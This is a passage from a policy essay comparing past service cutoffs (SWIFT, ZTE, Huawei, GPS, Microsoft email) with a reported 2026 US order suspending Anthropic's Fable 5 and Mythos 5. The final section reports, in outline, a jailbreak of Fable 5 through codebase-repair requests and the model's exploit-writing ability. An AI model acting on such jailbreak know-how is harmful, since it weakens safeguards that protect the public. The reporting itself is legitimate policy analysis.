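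Cutoffs also encourage other countries to find alternatives. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, notes that China's chip industry developed faster after the United States moved to limit its supplies, as did American efforts to find other sources of rare earth minerals after Chinese threats. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) expects the same with AI, though he admits that training frontier models is hard and the new efforts may fail. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term while pushing allies away in the longer term. If AGI arrived during that short term, the prospect of losing allies later might not deter a government much.

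### If one provider pulls far ahead

Most of these arguments assume that providers stay close in capability. The table shows how a large lead by one provider would affect each argument.

| Argument | Effect of a large lead |
|---|---|
| Several firms sell similar models | Fails, because no rival's model is similar any more |
| Users can fall back on open-weight copies | Survives for routine work, fails where only the best model will do |
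| No network effect ties users together | Still true, but a user who leaves has to accept a much worse model |
| Institutions adopt slowly | Survives for as long as the obstacles are human and legal |
| Cloud and chips already create the dependence | Weakens, because losing the model becomes a large extra loss |
| A cutoff costs the sender customers | Weakens, because customers have nowhere else to go and would probably return |

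Narayanan and Kapoor consider a sudden lead of this kind, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, highly implausible, but they acknowledge in their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Economists also disagree about less dramatic forms of concentration. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among model makers, while Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued that the market would probably end up in few hands because established firms control the specialised infrastructure that newcomers need.

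Dependence could also deepen even if no provider has a lead. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to escape thin margins by selling products that are harder to leave than models. Their extreme case is a "digital worker" that joins every team in a company, learns how the company operates and becomes, in effect, an employee that nobody can fire. The knowledge stored in the product could keep the customer from switching even if the underlying models remained interchangeable. If this happens, the argument that similar sellers limit a provider's leverage will apply only to an early stage of the market.

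### Where the two camps part

The disagreement comes down to four points:

1. Switching costs. Sceptics mostly count the work of sending requests to a different model, which is small. Their opponents count the staff a user has let go and the working knowledge it has left in one provider's product.

2. The quality of the fallback. Both camps can accept that open-weight models trail by months and still disagree about what share of important work needs the best model.

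3. The form of the restriction. Reiners and others who call a cutoff self-destructive have a complete shutdown in mind. Withholding only the newest model would cost the sender less. Hidden degradation, which means lowering the quality for some users without telling them, also undermines the market argument, since customers can't leave over a fault they haven't noticed. Ng reports that Anthropic at first silently weakened Fable 5's answers for users doing research on language models, then agreed after protests to tell them when it did so.

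4. The cost to the sender. Sceptics expect lost sales and lost allies to restrain any government. Leicht expects these costs to shrink as AGI makes the leading country less dependent on everyone else. It also matters who bears them, because a government can order a cutoff and leave a company to lose the revenue.

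## What cutoffs from finance, navigation and phone platforms did

Banks, phone makers, an oil refiner and an international court have already lost services they relied on, and their experience is the baseline for any claim that AGI would be different. Governments that cut off technology usually impose other measures at the same time, so it is often impossible to separate the losses caused by the cutoff from those caused by an oil embargo, a fine or a ban on chips.

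### How a payment crosses a border

SWIFT carries messages and never holds money. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, explain that banks make most foreign payments through accounts they keep at other banks, called correspondent accounts. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Brazilian exporter $100,000:

1. The importer's bank keeps dollars in an account at a New York bank, its correspondent. It sends that bank a SWIFT message asking it to pay.
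2. The New York bank takes $100,000 out of the account and sends it through the American domestic payment system to another New York bank, where the exporter's bank keeps its dollars.
3. That bank adds the money to the exporter's bank's account and sends a message to say so. The exporter's bank then credits the exporter.

The dollars never leave the United States, so a government can stop the payment either by blocking the messages or by closing the account. A bank that loses SWIFT but keeps its New York account can still send instructions by secure fax or another messaging system, though this is slower and more prone to error. Before SWIFT, when banks used telex, a single foreign payment often took more than ten messages. A bank that loses the account can't pay in dollars at all, even if it keeps SWIFT. European law governs SWIFT, which is a Belgian cooperative, while American law governs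 the accounts in New York.

Banks created SWIFT in 1973 partly to avoid depending on one provider. Citibank was developing its own messaging system, which it later tried to force on the banks it dealt with, and European banks feared an American monopoly over financial information. So 239 banks from 15 countries set up a network they would own together. Shared ownership protected them from Citibank but not from governments. By 2020 the network connected more than 11,000 institutions and had no major competitor.

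For years SWIFT resisted political pressure to cut off countries' banks. It refused to remove Myanmar's banks in 2004 and Israel's in 2014, and it objected when the European Parliament called for Russia's exclusion in 2014. SWIFT calls itself a neutral utility with no authority to make sanctions decisions.

### Iran in 2012 and in 2018

On 15 March 2012, Swift (2012) announced that an EU Council decision required it to disconnect Iranian banks under European sanctions, effective two days later. Swift's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number of banks at about 30, including Iran's central bank. The banks had some warning before the announcement, because American legislation had threatened financial messaging companies with sanctions the month before.

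Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The EU had stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and the United States was pressing other countries to buy less, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the banks' exclusion. Iran took payment for some of its remaining exports in local currencies, goods and gold, but these arrangements did not replace ordinary banking.

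In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The EU lifted its sanctions on many of the banks in January 2016 and SWIFT reconnected them, almost four years after it had cut them off. Iran is the clearest case here of a government changing a major policy, although the oil embargo probably did more than the loss of SWIFT to bring about the change. Even when the countries imposing sanctions get what they want, it is hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed. Cipriani and colleagues note that apartheid ended after years of sanctions on South Africa, yet by one estimate those sanctions cost the country less than 0.25 percent of its income a year.

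The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks again. This time the EU wanted them to stay connected. Iran Watch (2018) records that Washington had told SWIFT it could itself face American sanctions, while the EU had tried to bar SWIFT from complying. SWIFT suspended the banks in November, calling the step regrettable and saying it had acted to protect the stability of the global financial system.

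The United States got SWIFT to act by threatening sanctions, which it never had to impose. SWIFT is a European company and EU law did not require it to act, but it had far more to lose from American sanctions than from displeasing the EU.

Iran did not give way. From 2019 it broke the limits it had accepted, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the agreement allowed 3.67 percent. The United States was acting alone in 2018 and demanding more than it had in 2015, which partly explains the difference. Iran had also learned that compliance might not protect it, because its banks had lost access again 34 months after regaining it, when the American government changed its policy.

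In 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It matched payments for European exports to Iran against payments for European imports from Iran, so only the difference had to cross the border. INSTEX made its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020, but it went largely unused. European firms that also traded with the United States had good reason to avoid Iran even when they could get paid.

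### Russian banks from 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU published a regulation on 1 March 2022 that cut off seven Russian banks from SWIFT, effective 12 March. On 3 June it added three more, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, effective 14 June. Each group had 11 days' notice. The EU did not cut off Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas.

The Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) tracked Russian banks' payments through the main system that European banks use to settle large sums in euros. A bank's payments there almost stopped as soon as the EU excluded it from SWIFT or froze its assets. The Bundesbank could not see payments made through other systems, so the banks may have lost fewer payments overall than this drop suggests.

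Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, used records of individual Russian import and export transactions to measure the effect on trade. They estimated the following falls in Russia's trade with Western countries:

| Event | Imports from the West | Exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT exclusion of seven banks, March 2022 | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| SWIFT exclusion of three more banks, June 2022 | −36.7% | −17.3% |
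| Withdrawal of Western banks from Russia | −48.8% | −22.5% |

The largest effect came from company decisions that governments generally hadn't ordered. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan announced on 10 March 2022 that they would leave Russia, and Citi said five days later that it would close its commercial banking business there. Many Russian firms had used only a Western bank, so they had to find a new one before they could trade. A government that imposes a cutoff can do more damage than it planned, because private companies leave to avoid risk or bad publicity.

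Much of the harm fell on firms that stopped trading altogether. After the June exclusion, the number of Russian firms importing goods fell by 13.3 percent and the number exporting fell by 8.2 percent, while firms that kept trading lost much less. An average loss can hide this difference. A cutoff that ends a smaller company's foreign business may barely affect a larger competitor with several banks.

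Trade with non-Western countries held up better, although Russian exports to India dropped sharply. After the March exclusion, EU exports to Russia fell by 24 percent and American exports by 53 percent, but Chinese exports fell by less than 5 percent. Jiao and Wei find that paying in renminbi, the Chinese currency, reduced the effect of the exclusion, and they find no significant role for barter.

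Russia had started to prepare eight years earlier. In 2014, after the calls for its exclusion, its central bank built a messaging system called SPFS, which carried about a fifth of transfers within Russia by 2021. Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia* (2025) reports that SPFS had 177 foreign participants from 24 countries at the end of 2024. SPFS gave Russian banks a way to reach each other, but it could not supply dollars or replace the accounts that banks hold with each other. The Bank of Russia says the system works efficiently only between banks that already have a correspondent relationship.

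Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service reports in *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025) that 93 Russian institutions have been cut off from SWIFT since February 2022. The agency belongs to a government at war with Russia, so its figures need caution. It says messages sent by Russian users fell by 55.5 percent to 70 million in 2022, which implies about 157 million the year before, and then to 18 million in 2024, a total fall of nearly nine-tenths. Much of that fall probably came from banks switching systems while their customers kept paying each other, because the agency also says that domestic traffic has almost vanished from SWIFT, and Russian banks had SPFS, Russia's own messaging system, to take it over.

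China's payment system, CIPS, is a more complete substitute than SPFS because it settles payments as well as carrying messages, though only in renminbi. China opened it in 2015, mainly to encourage foreign use of its currency. It had 1,280 participants in January 2022. According to Zhou (2026), *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand*, an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, it had 1,766 at the end of 2025, of which 193 were direct participants. CIPS processed about 80 trillion yuan in 2021, or roughly 320 billion per working day. According to FXC Intelligence (2026), the daily average reached a record 920.5 billion in March 2026 and then fell back to 674 billion.

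CIPS doubled or tripled in five years, but from a very small base. Cipriani and colleagues put its payment volume at about 0.3 percent of SWIFT's and noted that most of its transactions still used SWIFT to send their messages. In 2020, 86 percent of the trade finance that passed through SWIFT was in dollars and 2 percent was in renminbi. The renminbi's gain since then also reflects China's own trade and its promotion of the currency, so sanctions can explain only part of it.

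Swift says that it disconnected more Russian institutions in 2025, and that in July the EU widened its messaging ban into a ban on all transactions with the banks concerned. European governments evidently thought that, after three years of messaging bans, the banks still had ways to transact that were worth blocking. The exclusion raised the cost of Russian trade and pushed some of it towards China, but Russia continued the war.

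### A Swiss bank threatened with losing its dollars

On 26 February 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, proposed a rule to cut a small Zurich bank, MBaer Merchant Bank, off from the American financial system. The rule would have barred American banks from holding accounts for MBaer and required them to take reasonable steps to refuse payments involving MBaer that reached them through other foreign banks. Without the second requirement, a bank that had lost its own New York account might still send payments through another bank's.

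MBaer was vulnerable to the threat because banks readily give up risky foreign clients. Checking them for money laundering is expensive, and authorities can punish a correspondent for failures by the bank it serves. Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 22 percent between 2011 and 2019, although the value of cross-border payments grew.

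The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped an appeal against its own regulator and went into liquidation. Chavez presents this as a bank folding when it faced the loss of dollars, and the timing supports him. But MBaer was already in serious trouble. FINMA (2026), the Swiss financial regulator, had withdrawn its licence three weeks earlier, after an investigation found that it had helped clients get round official asset freezes, though a court had suspended the withdrawal while MBaer appealed. High-risk clients had provided 98 percent of its most recent new assets.

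MBaer held 4.9 billion Swiss francs for almost 700 clients. Its fate was settled in a day, while the proposed American rule was still open for public comment. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell expected the rule to have little practical effect because the bank was already closing. FINMA did not explain why the bank changed its mind, so we can say at most that the American proposal removed any hope MBaer had of surviving even if its appeal succeeded.

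### The blurred GPS signal

Until May 2000, the United States added errors to the GPS signal that civilians used, a practice called Selective Availability. It did this to keep enemies from getting accurate positions, while American forces had an encrypted signal without the errors. Civilians everywhere could still find their position, but less precisely.

The US government estimated in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* that ending the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals would improve accuracy from within 100 metres to within 20. Measurements in the US National Geodetic Survey's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* show a proportionally larger improvement. At a station in Kentucky, 95 percent of readings fell within 45.0 metres the day before the change and within 6.3 metres the day after. The survey used a specialised receiver, so ordinary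 users would have seen larger errors. At stations from Alaska to Antarctica, the deliberate errors disappeared over a minute or two.

Users had found a workaround long before that. A receiver at a known location can compare its true position with its GPS position and broadcast the difference to nearby users as a correction. The US Coast Guard itself offered this service to ships in the 1990s. The military had also turned the errors off during the 1990–91 Gulf War, because many of its own troops were using civilian receivers.

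The United States did not use Selective Availability to win concessions from anyone, and it ended the practice in 2000 to make GPS more useful to civilians and businesses. The military planned to develop ways to deny GPS to enemies in particular regions instead of degrading the signal everywhere, according to the government's question-and-answer page on *Selective Availability*. In 2007 the United States decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which its archived page on *Selective Availability* describes as making the 2000 policy permanent. That is a stronger commitment than a promise, because a future president can't switch on a feature the satellites don't have, but it doesn't prevent regional denial.

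The best-known claim that the United States used GPS against a particular country concerns India. According to many Indian accounts, Washington refused to supply GPS data during the 1999 war with Pakistan around Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir. These accounts rest largely on later recollection, and it is unclear from them what Washington allegedly refused. GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, and Selective Availability made the civil signal less accurate for all users, so any refusal probably concerned the accurate military signal or detailed data for the area. Whether or not the story is true, Indians often cite it as a reason for building NavIC, India's regional navigation system. India approved the system in 2006 and completed its first full set of seven satellites in 2016.

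A 2019 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that losing GPS would cost about $1 billion a day. In 2023 the consultancy London Economics, working for the British government, estimated that a seven-day outage of satellite navigation would cost the United Kingdom £7.6 billion, or about £1.1 billion a day. The American estimate is under 2 percent of a day's national output, and the British one is around 15 percent. Britain is unlikely to depend on satellites that much more heavily, so the difference mostly reflects the methods used, such as the value placed on drivers' lost time. Both studies also assume a failure that hits everyone without warning. A country that had lost access for political reasons could turn to the European, Russian or Chinese satellites, which many receivers already use.

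### ZTE stops work

The quickest and most complete success for a sender came in 2018. ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment, relied on American components. In 2017 it admitted breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and agreed to a penalty and to a ban on American supplies that would be suspended as long as it complied. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible, but had paid them bonuses instead. The department therefore activated the ban on 15 April 2018.

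ZTE had almost no time to prepare. On 9 May, 24 days after the ban, it told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). It did not find other suppliers, and the halt lasted until the United States lifted the ban in mid-July.

Reuters' *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss* (2018) reports a net loss of 7.8 billion yuan for the first half of the year, against a profit of 2.3 billion a year earlier. The fine probably accounts for most of that loss. Telecompaper's *ZTE posts H1 loss of CNY 7.8 bln as revenues fall 27%* (2018) notes that ZTE had already reported a loss of 5.4 billion for the first quarter, which ended two weeks before the ban began, and the new $1 billion fine alone came to more than 6 billion yuan. Revenue is a better guide to the halt's effect, and it fell by 27 percent over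 the half-year, to 39.4 billion yuan. The ban covered about 11 of those 26 weeks, so if sales would otherwise have stayed level, they must have fallen by almost two-thirds during the ban. ZTE expected to return to a small profit in the third quarter.

To get its supplies back, ZTE paid the $1 billion and put another $400 million in an account, money it would forfeit if it broke the rules again. It replaced its whole board and senior leadership. It also accepted a team of compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department and a suspended ban that the department could activate for new violations, both for ten years.

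ZTE got even these terms with help from its own government. On 13 May, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast" because too many Chinese jobs were at risk. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, he did this against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials. A company whose country had nothing to offer Washington might not have had such help, which is why Leicht worries about countries that run out of things to bargain with.

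### Huawei without Google

In May 2019 the United States restricted supplies to Huawei, then the world's second-largest smartphone maker. Google could no longer provide its app store, maps, email and other services for new Huawei models. Phones already in use kept them, and temporary licences let suppliers support existing products into 2020. Huawei could still use the basic Android system because Google publishes its code. Its position resembled that of a user who has downloaded an open-weight model but loses the products the developer built around it.

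The cutoff barely affected customers in China, because Google's services were already unavailable there. Huawei reported that its revenue in China grew by about 36 percent in 2019 and 15 percent in 2020. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where customers relied on those services, revenue was flat in 2019 and fell by about 12 percent in 2020.

A second restriction did more damage. In 2020 the United States stopped chipmakers that used American technology from producing Huawei's advanced chips, and at the end of that year Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Revenue from its consumer business, which included phones, halved in 2021, from about 483 billion yuan to 243 billion. Most of this fall came after the loss of chips and the sale of Honor, although writers sometimes attribute it to the loss of Google's services.

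Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and put it on phones in June 2021. The early versions still ran Android apps. A version that did not came out in October 2024, more than five years after the cutoff. An operating system needs apps, and Huawei could persuade developers to write them because it had a huge home market. Its total revenue in 2024 was about 862 billion yuan, close to the 2020 peak of 891 billion. Huawei never reached a settlement like ZTE's, and its phones have not regained their earlier position outside China.

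### Office software in The Hague and in India

In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted, and moved to a Swiss provider.

Who disconnected Khan was disputed. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the Court had made the decision. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the Court to cut Khan off or lose all service. If those reports are right, the Court disconnected its own prosecutor to keep email for everyone else, and American sanctions on one man led a company to put pressure on an entire institution for fear of breaking the law.

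The loss was small because email is easy to replace. The Court kept its warrant in force through 2025. Later that year it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government. Moving an institution to new software takes much longer than opening a new mailbox, but the Court could do it while its existing system still worked.

In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging accounts, though neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the accounts about a week after suspending them. Nayara's larger difficulties came from shipowners and banks that no longer wanted its business. It had to cut production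 at its refinery, but its ownership did not change.

SpaceX's limits on Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service show that a company can also decide to restrict a service without a government order.

### The baseline

The table leaves out Kargil, because it isn't clear that a cutoff took place.

| Cutoff | Loss | Time to replace the service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian banks, 2012 | Oil exports more than halved, partly because of an oil embargo | No full replacement in almost four years | Iran accepted nuclear limits in 2015 |
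| Iranian banks, 2018 | Not separable from renewed oil sanctions | 16 months to the first INSTEX payment, then almost no use | SWIFT complied, Iran broke the limits |
| Russian banks, 2022 | Imports from the West down 24% after the March exclusion | Domestic messaging ready since 2014; renminbi a partial substitute for dollars and euros | The war continued |
| MBaer, 2026 | The whole bank | None | Dropped its appeal in a day |
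| Blurred GPS, to 2000 | Errors of 45 m instead of 6 m | Correction signals for some users | No demand; the sender stopped |
| ZTE, 2018 | Revenue down 27% in a half-year | None in three months | Paid $1.4 billion and accepted monitors |
| Huawei, 2019 | Revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa down 12% in 2020 | Over five years to a system without Android apps | No settlement |
| Court's prosecutor, 2025 | One email account | Quick for email, slow for office software | Warrant kept, software replaced |
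| Nayara, 2025 | Email and Teams for about a week | Days | Sued; ownership unchanged |

The cases only roughly fit a pattern of sudden losses, partial recoveries, few concessions and lasting investment in substitutes. Notice ranged from none for ZTE to six months for the 2018 SWIFT cutoff, and Huawei lost foreign customers gradually, as they replaced their phones. Recovery depended mainly on what a substitute needed to work. Nayara had a new email account within days because an email account needs nothing from anyone else, while Huawei's phone system took years because it needed thousands of app developers. No Russian or Iranian bank could build a substitute for the dollar.

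Governments rarely gave in, but organisations sometimes did. ZTE and SWIFT complied, and MBaer gave up its appeal. Each faced a threat to its whole business, and ZTE and SWIFT could end that threat by taking a specific step within their power. Russian banks and Nayara could not do this, because the banks could not end the war and Nayara could not make Rosneft sell its shares. In several cases the sender also wanted to weaken the target or deny it a capability, and set no terms that the target could meet. By Baldwin's test, slower growth at Huawei may count as a success for Washington.

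Pressure on intermediary companies was often more effective than pressure on the final target. American threats swayed SWIFT, and American sanctions apparently led Microsoft to press the Court. Western banks left Russia without being ordered to. This suggests that a government might be able to impose an AGI cutoff by frightening the cloud companies, software firms and consultants through which most organisations would get their AI, without confronting another government directly.

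Countries and companies invest in substitutes after cutoffs, and often start before them. Russia began developing SPFS, its alternative to SWIFT, when European politicians were only talking about excluding Russian banks. These projects have mostly given partial protection at home, and the ones that needed foreign partners, such as INSTEX, did worst.

An online AI model is most like office software in how easily a provider can withdraw it, since the provider can cut off either within minutes. Nayara recovered quickly only because other companies sold equally good email. ZTE had no equal supplier to turn to and stopped work in less than a month.

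## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models that customers were already using. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) calls this the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build other products. Public access to one of the models resumed 19 days later.

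### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Officials already influenced who could join Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. A source close to Anthropic said that the government had also asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic quickly did so. Other news accounts named the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denies any link to China.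 If the source is right, the first foreign company to lose an Anthropic model at Washington's request lost it without a legal order.

The trouble with Fable 5 started when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported that they had jailbroken the model. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

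Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Some accounts, including the New Statesman (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time allowed for responding to the written order. Either way, Anthropic missed the deadline. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His published log (Willison, 2026) shows the last reply at 9:57 pm and, at 9:59 pm, an error with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

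Users therefore lost the models less than five hours after the letter. The Russian banks had 11 days' notice before they lost SWIFT. ZTE had no notice but kept operating for weeks, presumably on parts it had in stock, whereas users of an online model have no stock to draw on.

### How a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Normally, an exporter checks its product against public rules to see whether it needs one. The department had used such letters before, for instance to restrict Nvidia's sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The procedure is quick because it needs no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed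 the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. If access to Fable 5 counts as receiving technology, then letting a Canadian engineer on a work visa use it in Chicago would be an export to Canada.

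To comply with the order, Anthropic had to separate its foreign users from its American ones immediately, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Letting a foreigner through by mistake might have exposed the company to prosecution, so it switched the models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them.

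A similar order might work differently next time, because a provider with good records of its users' nationality could block foreigners and keep serving Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. Blocking only foreigners would avoid most of the harm within the United States, which would make a US threat against foreign users easier to believe.

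### An untested legal power

Many lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's own bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The order's scope is also odd, because one of the two provisions it cites concerns military intelligence agencies in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the ban applied equally to Britons and Canadians.

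The government's best reply may be distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train a copy. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay disputes this by pointing to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

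No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case after access returned, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The episode shows that the government could get an American AI company to obey such an order within hours. The legal uncertainty may matter little in practice, because a company facing prosecution has good reason to comply before a court rules.

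### Two accounts of the reason

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that the jailbreak had prompted the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that officials would not have acted if it had fixed the problem or paused access. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave another reason, saying that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. That would have been a reason to restrict Fable 5 even if its safeguards were perfect. Democratic senator Mark Kelly said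 that he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any faults. It later found in tests that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from the result.

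Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But the weakness of one jailbreak doesn't settle whether the response was justified, because officials may have feared that the next one would reach Mythos 5's full abilities. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of them.

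Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk. This hostility may have made officials quicker to act, although nobody has shown that it caused the order. Under all of these explanations, the dispute was between the US government and an American company, and foreign users were not a party to it.

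### The return, and what Anthropic promised

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

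| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer to regain access than those who used Anthropic's own services. The model also came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

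According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic's own list of commitments was more specific, promising government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company also promised to work on a common security standard for the industry.

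This case shows the government's leverage over an AI company. According to officials, Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 when they asked. Once it needed a licence to supply the model to its customers, it withdrew the model the same day and reached terms in under three weeks. Like ZTE, Anthropic could end the pressure by taking steps within its own power. But ZTE had stopped work altogether, whereas Anthropic lost its two newest products and kept selling the rest. Anthropic's promises cost it far less than ZTE's $1.4 billion, and some of them extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Its upcoming stock market listing also gave it a reason to end the dispute quickly.

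### What users lost

The clearest losses were in cyber defence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered defenders in partner countries. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June. If Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses better than any other model, as Anthropic says, defenders had few substitutes for it. None of these sources gives the number of weaknesses that went unpatched as a result.

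Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations. Legion had a legal interest in making the harm sound large, and it had used the model for three days at most. If the claim is accurate, it shows how quickly a small software company can start relying on a new model, though a company is unlikely to forget how to work with its old model in three days.

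The technology research firm Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live so briefly. Its advice still helps describe what a longer cutoff would involve. It told companies to list every process that used the models and rank the processes by how critical they were and how hard a mistake would be to reverse. Companies should then choose a replacement for each process themselves rather than simply accept Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model. Gartner recommended pausing work that couldn't tolerate a drop in quality, and warned that work requiring the most advanced capability might "fail back" to people. The argument about lost skills would apply to this last category.

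Most users were probably far from that position. If the ministry in the earlier example had used Fable 5 and switched at once to Opus 4.8, losing 2 units of value a month, it would have lost about 1.3 units over 19 days, compared with 72 over two years in the original case.

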